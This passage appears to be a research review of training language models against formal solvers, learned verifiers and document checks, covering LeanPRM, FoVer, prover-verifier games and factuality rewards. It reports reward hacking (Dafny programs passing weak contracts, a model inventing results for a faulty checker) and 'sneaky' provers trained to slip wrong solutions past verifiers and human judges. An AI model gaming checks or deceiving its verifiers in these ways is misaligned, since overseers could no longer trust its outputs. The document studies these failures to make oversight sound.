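These are the only experiments here that go far beyond logic, mathematics and games. The 37 test sets include medical exams, general knowledge and common sense, and the two smaller models improved in every category. The biggest gains were still on formal puzzles. On ProofWriter, for example, the smallest model's share of problems with four right answers rose from 7.4% to 92.6%.

The gains elsewhere are harder to explain by better logic. Z3 has no medical knowledge, so the model must supply the medical facts as premises, and the solver can confirm only what follows from them. Part of the improvement probably comes from learning to use the solver. The untrained model had to use the same interface, and 41.3% of its calls produced errors, compared with 19.0% after training.

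### When the solver approves the wrong formula

A solver checks formulas, so it can accept invalid inferences and reject valid ones if the text is mistranslated. Suppose the rule "Only managers have access" is translated into a formula that means "Every manager has access". If a model concludes that Bea has access because she is a manager, the solver accepts the inference and PROOF-R1 would award the full 1.0, although the original rule does not guarantee access to any manager. If another premise states that Carl has access, the original rule implies that he is a manager, but the solver would reject that inference and the model would earn only 0.1. Training on many such examples would teach the model to misread "only".

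Using more solvers doesn't show whether the formulas match the sentences they translate. When Zhang and colleagues rechecked the steps of their 7-billion-parameter model with three other tools, the share of valid steps did not change. This is good evidence against a bug in one solver, but all the tools checked the same formulas. Their proof that an accepted derivation is sound explicitly assumes that the formulas are faithful to the sentences and that the premises do not contradict each other.

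Anything follows from contradictory premises, so if a translation makes Alex both a manager and not a manager, the solver will accept any claim. To prevent this, Sequent-Prover counts a claim as proved only if the premises can all be true together. Its filter also removes translations that lead to a wrong answer. But on a yes-or-no question, a bad translation still has a good chance of reaching the right answer and becoming a training example. Ganguly and colleagues accept that no automatic check can certify that a formula preserves the meaning of a question.

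Nobody seems to have measured how often training rewards mistranslated sentences, but there is a close parallel in programming. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a verifier proves that each program satisfies its contract. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan read a small sample of the programs and found that some had not solved the task at all.

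One contract required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's program always returned 0. Another contract mentioned a helper function that already calculated the remaining area of a farm, which was the whole task, so the model's program called that function. The verifier was right to accept both programs, because they did what the contracts required. People can make the same mistake when they write a specification, but reinforcement learning searches for such gaps and makes the programs that exploit them more probable.

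Tan then had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate a larger set of tasks on difficulty, how faithfully the contract expressed the task, and how much of the solution the contract gave away. Only 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks passed. In a new run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times did better, and its share of verified programs rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The verifier still checks exactly whether a program meets its contract, but whether passing that check means anything now depends partly on a language model's judgement of the contracts.

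## Experiments on verifiers trained with machine-checked labels

A solver can check a formula, but not whether the formula correctly translates a sentence. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the solver, or a proof assistant, only to create training data, labelling each step of many derivations as correct or incorrect. A model trained on these labels then judges steps written in ordinary prose, so people can use it as a verifier without formalising anything.

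The method also avoids the cost of human labels like those in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected. Human labels also contain mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

### FoVer: formal training, informal tests

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the method called FoVer. A language model solves problems in formal notation, and a tool checks every step. Suppose the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", and the model has to derive C. It first derives B from A and "A implies B". The solver Z3 accepts this step. The model then derives C from B and "A implies B". C follows from the premises, but not from those two statements alone, so the second step gets the label "incorrect".

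The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them faulty. Half the steps come from the logic problems of Morishita and colleagues, with labels from Z3. The rest come from formal proofs that proposed answers to school word problems are right, with labels from Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned two models to output "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, then tested them on reasoning in English.

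The clearest gains were on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. A verifier's score here is how often it rates a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 50%. Training raised this score from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

In a second test, the verifier picked one of seven solutions to each question, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The table shows how often the chosen solution was right.

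| Questions | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 48.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Academic subjects other than mathematics | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Puzzles about times, positions and word order | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

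In the last three rows, which are furthest from the training tasks, Llama improved a lot on two and got slightly worse on the academic questions. None of Qwen's changes on these three were statistically significant. A Qwen verifier trained on PRM800K did better on the academic questions, at 62.0%, although its human labels covered only mathematics.

Kamoi and colleagues did not need the training method that Morishita and colleagues had used to counter forgetting. They suggest this is because a verifier gives the same kind of output, "correct" or "incorrect", whether or not the input is formal.

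Formal labels can also make a verifier too strict. In one solution, the answer had to be a whole number between 4.2 and 5.444..., and one step rounded the upper limit to 5.44. The rounding doesn't change the answer, which is 5, but training lowered the Llama verifier's score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68.

Other exact tools can supply labels. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used a planning program to label about a million moves in puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. An impossible move scores 0, a move after which the goal is out of reach scores 0.25, a legal move on a longer route scores 0.75, and a move on a shortest route scores 1, so the labels measure efficiency as well as validity. Adding these examples to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved verifiers on mathematics and, even more, on other kinds of reasoning.

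### LeanPRM: each step in prose and in Lean

FoVer used formal training steps and school-level mathematics. *LeanPRM*, from October 2026, attaches machine-checked labels to prose proofs of much harder theorems.

1. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step is a sentence of ordinary mathematics paired with a line of Lean. The model never sees Lean's response, because it would then repair its mistakes or give up, and the training set needs genuine mistakes.
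2. Lean checks the lines in order. Every step before the first failure gets the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones get "incorrect".
3. A second model call reads Lean's error message and decides whether the fault is in the mathematics or only in the code. It may try once to repair the code without changing the mathematics. If the proof passes, this call also checks that the prose matches the Lean.

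The verifier trains on the prose and its labels, without the Lean.

One theorem states that for every k of at least 2 and every bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the kth powers of its own divisors. The model tried n = 1, and Lean rejected step 4, which falsely claims that 1 is greater than every N. Step 5 correctly shows that 1 divides the sum, which is also 1, but it gets the label "incorrect" because it comes after the failure.

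The final corpus has 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them incorrect, with 152,005 labelled steps. About 93% of the incorrect proofs are for theorems from one collection, and 75% of the correct ones are for theorems from another. A verifier could therefore have done well by recognising which collection a theorem came from. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the rarer kind of proof within each collection until correct and incorrect proofs were equally common.

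The verifier writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. It learns through GRPO, with the reward

r = 0.7 · R + 0.3 · V.

V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof with an error, R is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. For a proof without errors, R is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

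If steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect, a verifier that rejects only step 6 accepts all four correct steps and rejects half of the incorrect ones, so R = 1 · 0.5 = 0.5. Its verdict is right, so its reward is 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Accepting every step would earn nothing, and rejecting every step would earn only the 0.3 for the verdict. Rejecting steps 4, 5 and 6 would earn 0.7 · 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.825, so in this proof the reward is higher for starting to reject one step too early than one step too late.

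### The comparison at equal training

The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-4B with the same settings for 500 updates: one on LeanPRM, one on PRM800K, and one on solving mathematical problems, with a reward based on the final answer. The table compares them with the untrained model on five benchmarks, each scored out of 100.

| Benchmark | Measure | Untrained | Trained to solve problems | PRM800K | LeanPRM |
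|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | Proofs with every step labelled correctly | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | Verdicts on difficult solutions | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | Verdicts on proofs for Olympiad-level problems | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | Finding the first error | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | Finding the first error, or accepting a correct solution | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

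LeanPRM did best on four of the five benchmarks. One of the four, LeanPRM-Bench, comes from the same pipeline and the same Claude models as the training data, so the other three wins are better evidence. The comparison with the verifier trained on PRM800K is also more informative than the one with the untrained model, because both trained verifiers had learned the response format. Badly formatted responses count as wrong, which is probably part of the reason the untrained model scored below 50 on Hard2Verify, where guessing would score 50.

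Training on final answers raised the solver's accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but made it no better at judging proofs. This result may not hold for models of other sizes.

The advantage is smaller when the verifier chooses between proofs. Given 16 proofs of the same Olympiad-level problem, the LeanPRM verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for a random choice. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all proofs when only about 30% were correct, so even if it accepted every correct proof, it must have accepted at least 70% of the faulty ones.

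"Equal training" here means an equal number of updates. The 500 updates amounted to about three passes through the LeanPRM verifier's data, but covered less than half of the PRM800K verifier's much larger dataset. But the PRM800K verifier had improved little on its validation data in the second half of training, so more updates would probably not have closed the gap between the two.

### When Lean rejects a sound step

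Lean checks each line of code exactly, but the label on the sentence beside it can be wrong. For example, a line can fail because it names a library theorem in the wrong form, even if the sentence is mathematically correct. The second model call is supposed to catch such cases, and the researchers audited its work with another model, Claude Opus 5, which didn't see the labels.

In the first audit, Opus 5 disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled "correct", but found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labelled "incorrect". In a second audit, it checked 30 rejected steps from each of six error classes. In four classes that describe formalisation faults, it judged 23 to 28 of the 30 steps sound, so the researchers removed all proofs with these errors from the corpus. They kept the mathematical classes, although Opus 5 also judged 13 of 30 steps sound in the two largest, "unjustified assumption" and "invalid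 inequality bound". According to the researchers, most of these steps were correct, but their Lean lines failed for formal reasons.

These two classes make up about half of the incorrect proofs in the final corpus. If the audit is right, roughly 900 of the 4,264 incorrect proofs have their first "incorrect" label on a sound step, not counting any in the four mathematical classes that the second audit left out. The estimate is rough because 13 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 61%, and the judge can also be wrong.

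One of the paper's examples seems to be mislabeled. The theorem concerns 1,985 different whole numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. There are nine such primes, so sorting the numbers by which primes occur an odd number of times gives 2⁹ = 512 types. Step 5 is the claim that any n of these numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs of the same type. While more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a type, so that pair can be set aside and the process repeated. Lean rejected the accompanying line, and the step is labeled "unjustified assumption", but the prose argument is sound.

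The real gap is in step 6, which counts pairs by the square roots of their products. Different pairs can have the same root, since 2 × 8 and 1 × 16 are both 16. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged step 6 as the first error, so the benchmark counts their answers as wrong. A LeanPRM verifier trained for longer rejected step 5 and received full credit.

Training with this reward teaches the verifier to repeat such errors. Suppose all six steps of a proof are sound but the fifth is wrongly labeled incorrect. If the verifier correctly accepts every step, its reward is 0. If it rejects steps 5 and 6, its reward is 1, so training makes this mistaken rejection more likely.

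The harm from labeling mistakes depends on their pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning. But when the checker also accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Mistakes in LeanPRM's labels are unlikely to be random, because some kinds of argument are short in prose but awkward to write in Lean. A verifier could learn to score those arguments too low.

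The result on ProcessBench may be a sign of this. The researchers think LeanPRM lost there mainly because its training labels and ProcessBench's labels follow different rules. LeanPRM rejects any step without adequate justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. At three successive points in a longer training run, the number of objections that came before the marked error rose from 158 to 236 and then 379. This fits their explanation, but a verifier that had learned from wrong labels to reject sound steps would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that only an audit of the early objections could show which explanation is right.

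If a developer used such a verifier to reward a model that writes proofs, being too strict would probably do less harm than being too lenient. Egashira and colleagues found that when a checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and went on to learn the task. A model that writes proofs could similarly learn to spell out its steps. A lenient verifier rewards faulty proofs, and the earlier calculation with imperfect verifiers showed how training can concentrate on the mistakes that a verifier misses.

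The researchers have proposed using LeanPRM verifiers as a training reward but have not yet done so. Experience with other process reward models (PRMs) is discouraging. Gupta and Joshi describe one case in which 43% of the apparent gain from training against a PRM disappeared when the responses were rephrased, so the model had partly learned a style that the PRM scored highly.

### The missing control

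LeanPRM differs from PRM800K in more than the source of its labels. It consists of full proofs, while PRM800K consists of short solutions with a final answer, and three of the benchmarks on which LeanPRM gave better results use proofs or other hard, open-ended problems. Isolating the effect of Lean would require training a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model. The researchers did not do this, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of Lean's labels from the benefit of using proofs as training material. FoVer's experiments have the same limitation, because the verifiers it was compared with were also trained on different problems.

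Labels from a language model would be a serious alternative to machine-checked labels. Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote most of the proofs, judged proofs and solutions better than the LeanPRM verifier on all four outside benchmarks when prompted to judge them. On IMO-GradingBench it scored 80.7, compared with 66.4 for LeanPRM. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains verifiers on labels from a model that checks each solution up to 16 times, without reference answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a verifier trained without step labels or reference answers. It was competitive with several verifiers trained on human labels at choosing the best of eight solutions. It was also a more robust reward in reinforcement learning than a verifier trained on true labels, which the model being trained quickly learned to exploit. Beating PRM800K is therefore not enough to show that a verifier needs machine-checked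 labels.

On the other hand, a model judge may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the proof, a weakness Lean does not share. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, automatic step labels can be worse than those from people or model judges, but keeping only the labels on which different methods agree makes them more reliable. Combining Lean with a model judge might therefore work better than using either alone, particularly if the judge reviewed only the steps that Lean rejects, where most of the disputed labels are.

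### Beyond mathematics

LeanPRM was tested only on mathematical benchmarks, so its results show transfer from formal to informal mathematics but are not evidence about other subjects. FoVer provides some evidence of wider transfer, mostly on questions where the needed facts are in the text. In one puzzle, Lisa saw Sarah at the office from 11am to 2pm, and the task was to say when Sarah could have gone to an art show. One step in a solution gave the answer as 11am to 2pm, which contradicts what Lisa saw. The untrained verifier gave this step a score of 0.94, and the FoVer verifier gave it 0.06.

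Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain FoVer's transfer with a PAC-Bayes bound, a standard kind of guarantee that limits a model's error on new examples based on its error on the training examples. Their bound is the sum of the rate of wrong labels, the distance between the training and test tasks, and other terms that cannot be negative. The distance is 0 if the two sets of tasks have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. At a distance of 0.30, the bound must therefore be at least 0.30, but their table gives 0.252.

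Even without this mistake, the bound would not explain the transfer. Formal proofs and English prose have almost no steps in common, so the distance between them is close to 1, and a bound of 1 allows the verifier to be wrong every time. More training data would not help, because the theorem on sample size covers only target errors larger than the distance.

Outside mathematics, judging individual steps may not be the best way to check an answer. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of verifier across 14 subjects. In mathematics, verifiers that score steps did better than ones that score whole answers, at least when neither wrote out its reasoning. Across the 14 subjects this advantage disappeared, and the most reliable verifier wrote a critique and then gave a single verdict on the whole answer.

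They blame noisy step labels from a language model and errors that accumulate over long derivations. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will accept a sound derivation of 10 steps 82% of the time but one of 40 steps only 45% of the time. Treating everything after the first error as incorrect is also a problem, because a model may notice its mistake and correct it. LeanPRM uses this rule too, which makes sense for a finished proof but not for a derivation in which the model is still working out the answer.

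Exact labels might reduce the noise, but formal tools can supply them only for steps that someone can formalise. These labels also don't help with premises, just as Z3 could not supply medical facts. A verifier trained on proofs may correctly classify as valid the inference that a contract without a witness's signature is void under a rule requiring one, but it can't determine from that training whether the country in question has such a rule.

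*ContextPRM* (2025) aims to make a verifier work across different subjects by training it to judge whether each step is coherent with its context, rather than whether it is correct. This improved the choice of answers in subjects where earlier verifiers had performed poorly. But an argument from a false premise can be coherent, so rewarding a model for coherence alone would not train it to get its premises right.

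## Experiments on derivations written for weaker models and people to check

A verifier trained on finished proofs may fail once a model starts writing to get its approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore alternately trained the verifier and the model writing the solutions, so that the verifier learned from new attempts to fool it. Their OpenAI study was the first large test of a prover-verifier game, which earlier researchers had tried only on toy problems. They wanted the solutions to be legible, meaning that a reader can follow them well enough to notice any error.

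The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school word problems without the prover-verifier game, rewarding it only for right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and ended up largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with little time to check these solutions made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimised ones.

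### The game

The prover is a large model, and the verifier is a small one pretrained with about a thousandth as much computing power. A prompt gives the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, the prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates highly, but the solutions must be right in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to rate right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover against it. Both models restart from their original weights every round, so only the verifier's training solutions change between rounds. These include wrong solutions that fooled the verifier in earlier rounds, now labelled as wrong.

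In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and that her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the solution with the question.

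The reward depends on how a solution's rating compares with the average for the same problem and role. Suppose the ratings of four solutions differ from that average by +2, +1, −1 and −2.

| Solution | Rating | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

This reward penalizes the helpful prover as much for a correct solution that the verifier scores low as for an incorrect one that it scores high. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always put correctness first, but it worked less well. They think this was because the two prover roles soon settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

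The verifier's size also affected the results. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and produced weak, repetitive provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a tiny verifier may be unable to check the work and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They could not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

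### Completeness, soundness and the equilibrium

Kirchner and colleagues adapt the completeness and soundness conditions of interactive proofs. In the strict version, completeness also requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly, while soundness only has to hold against provers from the same model family. The researchers relax both conditions because no neural network is likely to meet either. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should usually accept its right solutions and seldom accept wrong solutions that a prover found with limited training.

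Tolerating some error also has a theoretical advantage. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that a proof system with no soundness error can handle only problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have certificates that are quick to check. The questioning that showed two graphs to be different depends on allowing a small risk of error.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the strict conditions hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first and the provers give their best response. If the verifier accepted a wrong solution, the sneaky prover would submit it, and the verifier would have done better by rejecting it.

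This argument requires a sneaky prover that always finds the verifier's weak spot, so the theorem allows a prover to be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. The argument also requires a verifier that can reach zero error, but the experiment uses a small verifier because it is less capable than the prover. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models are probabilistic, that they cover only some of the possible functions, and that training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments, in which newly trained sneaky provers needed more and more steps to fool the verifiers from later rounds.

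### Judges with 45 seconds

The main human study had 75 paid judges. They had 45 seconds to decide whether each proposed solution to a problem was correct, without scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. The solutions came from the original prover, the helpful prover after each round, and the model trained only for right answers at two stages of its training. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a judge who accepted everything would score 50%. They excluded four judges who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

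Judges became slower and less accurate as training for right answers continued, particularly on problems that the model could not reliably solve. When they checked the helpful prover's solutions, they became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original prover, which had learned from mathematics written by people, and judges assessed the two provers' solutions about equally well.

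The study left out problems that a prover always or never solved. A more accurate prover still makes mistakes mainly on hard problems, so some of the judges' difficulty with the answer-only model may have come from harder problems rather than from the writing.

The evidence on deliberate deception is weaker. Judges caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but this was a pilot with ten judges and a one-minute limit. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data. Fatigue could explain the decline, whereas learning should have made the judges better. The pilot also included provers rewarded only for a high rating, whether their solutions were right or wrong, and how well people judged those solutions did not change significantly.

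### The legibility tax

The game's prover gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for right answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of about 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model.

The comparison may overstate how much accuracy the game gives up for legibility. The answer-only model's solutions were still fairly readable early in training, so if training had stopped at 60% accuracy, they might have been about as legible as those of the game's prover. Kirchner and colleagues accept that they could have stopped earlier, but say they know of no principled way to choose when. Showing that the game was worth the lost accuracy would require comparing the two methods at equal accuracy.

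The game also depends on known answers, which are used to label the verifier's training data and to reward the prover. Kirchner and colleagues used one set of school problems, enlarged with 100,000 synthetic examples. They hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to subjects without them, but they did not test this. In those subjects, the developer would have to use other signals, such as how convincing a solution is.

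### Derivations that a weaker model can continue

Legibility can also be defined as whether a weaker partner can take over a derivation partway through. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a "senior" model and a frozen "junior" write each solution together, with coin flips deciding which one continued. Training reinforced the senior's part only when the joint answer was right. Before this training, one senior had learned to repeat every calculation in special double brackets, which the junior did not use. Within 20 updates, the share of its solutions with this notation fell from 99% to 0%, and the senior remained more accurate than the junior.

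*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to competition mathematics, using a copy of the untrained model as the junior. Working alone, the tandem-trained model did about as well as one trained with GRPO. When each model alternated reasoning steps with the junior, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for the GRPO-trained model.

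The results show no legibility tax, but the test is also easier to pass. Jiao and colleagues warn that a joint success does not prove that the junior understood the senior's reasoning, since the junior may correct errors or reason partly on its own. The junior also never has to reject anything, whereas the judges in the OpenAI study had to notice when an argument was wrong. A model may be able to continue an argument without noticing that it is wrong.

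Ordinary training does not reliably produce derivations that help weaker models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weak models the opening parts of 84,396 derivations by 12 open models and counted how often the weak models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful derivations (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was among the four most accurate, so a model can be both accurate and helpful to weaker ones.

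### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The helpful prover must find an answer and justify it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating these tasks, and Kim and Lee did. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and convince a smaller verifier. In the sneaky role, it is given the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

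The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but its prompt includes that answer and an instruction to end with it. The ordinary game's score may also be low because its prover had no room for rough working before writing the solution. Kim and Lee say this could have contributed to the tax.

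Kim and Lee did not test the important question of whether people find the translations easier to check. They report that the text became shorter and better structured, but one of their examples suggests that shorter is not always better. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver wrote out the total as 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, both translators showed only the calculation 3 × 42 = 126, after which the faithful one gave the answer as 168 and the sneaky one gave it as 126. Both left out the addition, which would show a reader which answer is right.

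The reward also does little to discourage persuasive wrong answers. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation that convinces the verifier less than average gets −2. One that is more convincing than average gets a penalty equal to its normalised rating, which cannot exceed about 1.73 in a group of four. An above-average translation of a wrong answer therefore always gets a higher reward than a below-average one.

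A translated derivation is weak evidence of how the solver reached its answer. "Faithful" means only that the final answers match. The translator is prompted to keep the same reasoning, but the reward does not depend on whether it does. If the solver guessed correctly, a good translator could supply a valid argument that the solver never used.

This need not matter for checking the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses the phrase "verifiability without transparency" for cases where a person can justifiably accept a claim by testing its support, without knowing how the model produced it. Certificates work the same way. But the person needs checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and a fluent rewrite alone does not provide them. A reader who can check only half of a translation can't use that half to judge whether the solver was careful with the rest.

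Separating the translator from the solver does have one advantage for anyone studying the solver. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's working to look good may teach the model to hide its intentions. With a translator, developers don't have to train the solver's original working this way and can still read it, although it may not be a complete account of the solver's reasoning either.

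### Errors that people miss in images

Besides making solutions easier to check, training can help human judges by penalizing most heavily the errors that people are likely to miss. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about images in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, using a distinction between obvious and elusive errors from an earlier paper, *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026).

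Sixty-five volunteers judged whether statements matched images, with five people per statement and 20 seconds each. An error counts as obvious if at least four of the five caught it. It counts as elusive if at most two caught it, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. For a picture of a boat under a cloudy sky, 80% of volunteers rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden.

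Pang and colleagues started from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions on which the attempts are all right or all wrong. They increased the penalty for a wrong answer according to the share of volunteers who had misjudged that item, and adjusted the strength of this weighting during training. At the initial strength of 0.5, an item that four of five volunteers got wrong has 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 times the usual weight. If three of eight attempts are right, then, leaving aside a constant factor, the advantage of each right attempt rises from +0.625 to +0.875 and that of each wrong attempt falls from −0.375 to −0.525. The original GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the extra weight, so the researchers dropped that step.

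| Model | Training | All questions | Questions with elusive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 57.5% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Accuracy only | 70.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Weighted | 72.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 66.9% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy only | 77.8% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Weighted | 78.3% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | None | 60.7% | 32.7% |
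| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Accuracy only | 77.3% | 56.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Weighted | 79.0% | 65.1% |

On elusive errors, weighting added 5.78 to 9.72 points to the gains from accuracy-only training, and overall accuracy rose slightly too. A simpler version with a fixed weight did a little better overall on the two Qwen models, but worse on elusive errors.

Ten people then looked for errors in image descriptions by the three versions of LLaVA, without knowing which version had written them. They judged 100 erroneous sentences from each version and caught 70% of the untrained model's errors, 60% after accuracy-only training and 77.2% after weighted training. With so few sentences, the drop from 70% to 60% could be partly due to chance, but it is consistent with the results on the dataset, where accuracy-only training cut LLaVA's error rate by 58% on questions with obvious errors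 and by only 36% on those with elusive ones. A larger share of the remaining errors was therefore hard to notice. The weighting changes which errors remain but does not reward the model for writing more clearly.

The number of unnoticed errors can fall even when each error is harder to notice. If the detection rates from the descriptions also applied to the dataset's questions, a reader would miss an error in about 12% of the untrained model's answers, 9% after accuracy-only training and 5% after weighted training. This estimate is rough because the two tasks differ and because, for the descriptions, the models were prompted to guess boldly so that they would make errors. The method requires a reference answer for every training question and human judgements for the questions it weights.

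## Experiments on factual claims checked against documents

Most premises about the world, such as where Marie Curie was born, cannot be derived from axioms, so a solver or proof assistant cannot check them. To train models to get such facts right, researchers compare a model's output with documents and reward the model when the two agree.

### From an answer to a score

According to *EAVer* (2026), most programs that check long answers extract the factual claims, search for evidence, and predict whether the evidence supports each claim. In VeriScore, a widely used checker, language models extract and judge the claims, and the evidence comes from a web search. The simplest score is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

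Suppose a model writes a short biography of Marie Curie with ten claims, and the documents support eight. The other two are that she was born in Kraków (it was Warsaw) and that she won her second Nobel Prize in 1913 (it was 1911). The precision is 8/10 = 0.8. Leaving out the two false claims would raise it to 1, but the model may be unable to identify them. It can reach a precision of 1 more safely by writing only that Marie Curie was a scientist, so rewarding precision alone favours saying less.

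One remedy is to divide the number of supported claims by the total plus one.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Supported ÷ (total + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Without the two false claims | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| "Marie Curie was a scientist" | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Original plus 20 true facts about Poland | 28 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The one-claim answer now scores lowest, but the padded answer scores highest, even though it still contains both errors.

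### Adding detail and relevance

The adjusted score comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Meta first released in August 2025. Before training anything, they tested existing models on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. Web evidence supported 44.7% of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. The figures were 38.3% for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, and 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. Both reasoning models did worse than their counterparts on all six sets. The researchers suspect the cause is reinforcement learning on mathematics and code with too little attention to factual accuracy, but comparing finished models can't isolate that cause.

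They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, first by imitating its own best-scoring responses and then with a version of GRPO. The reward was

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W.

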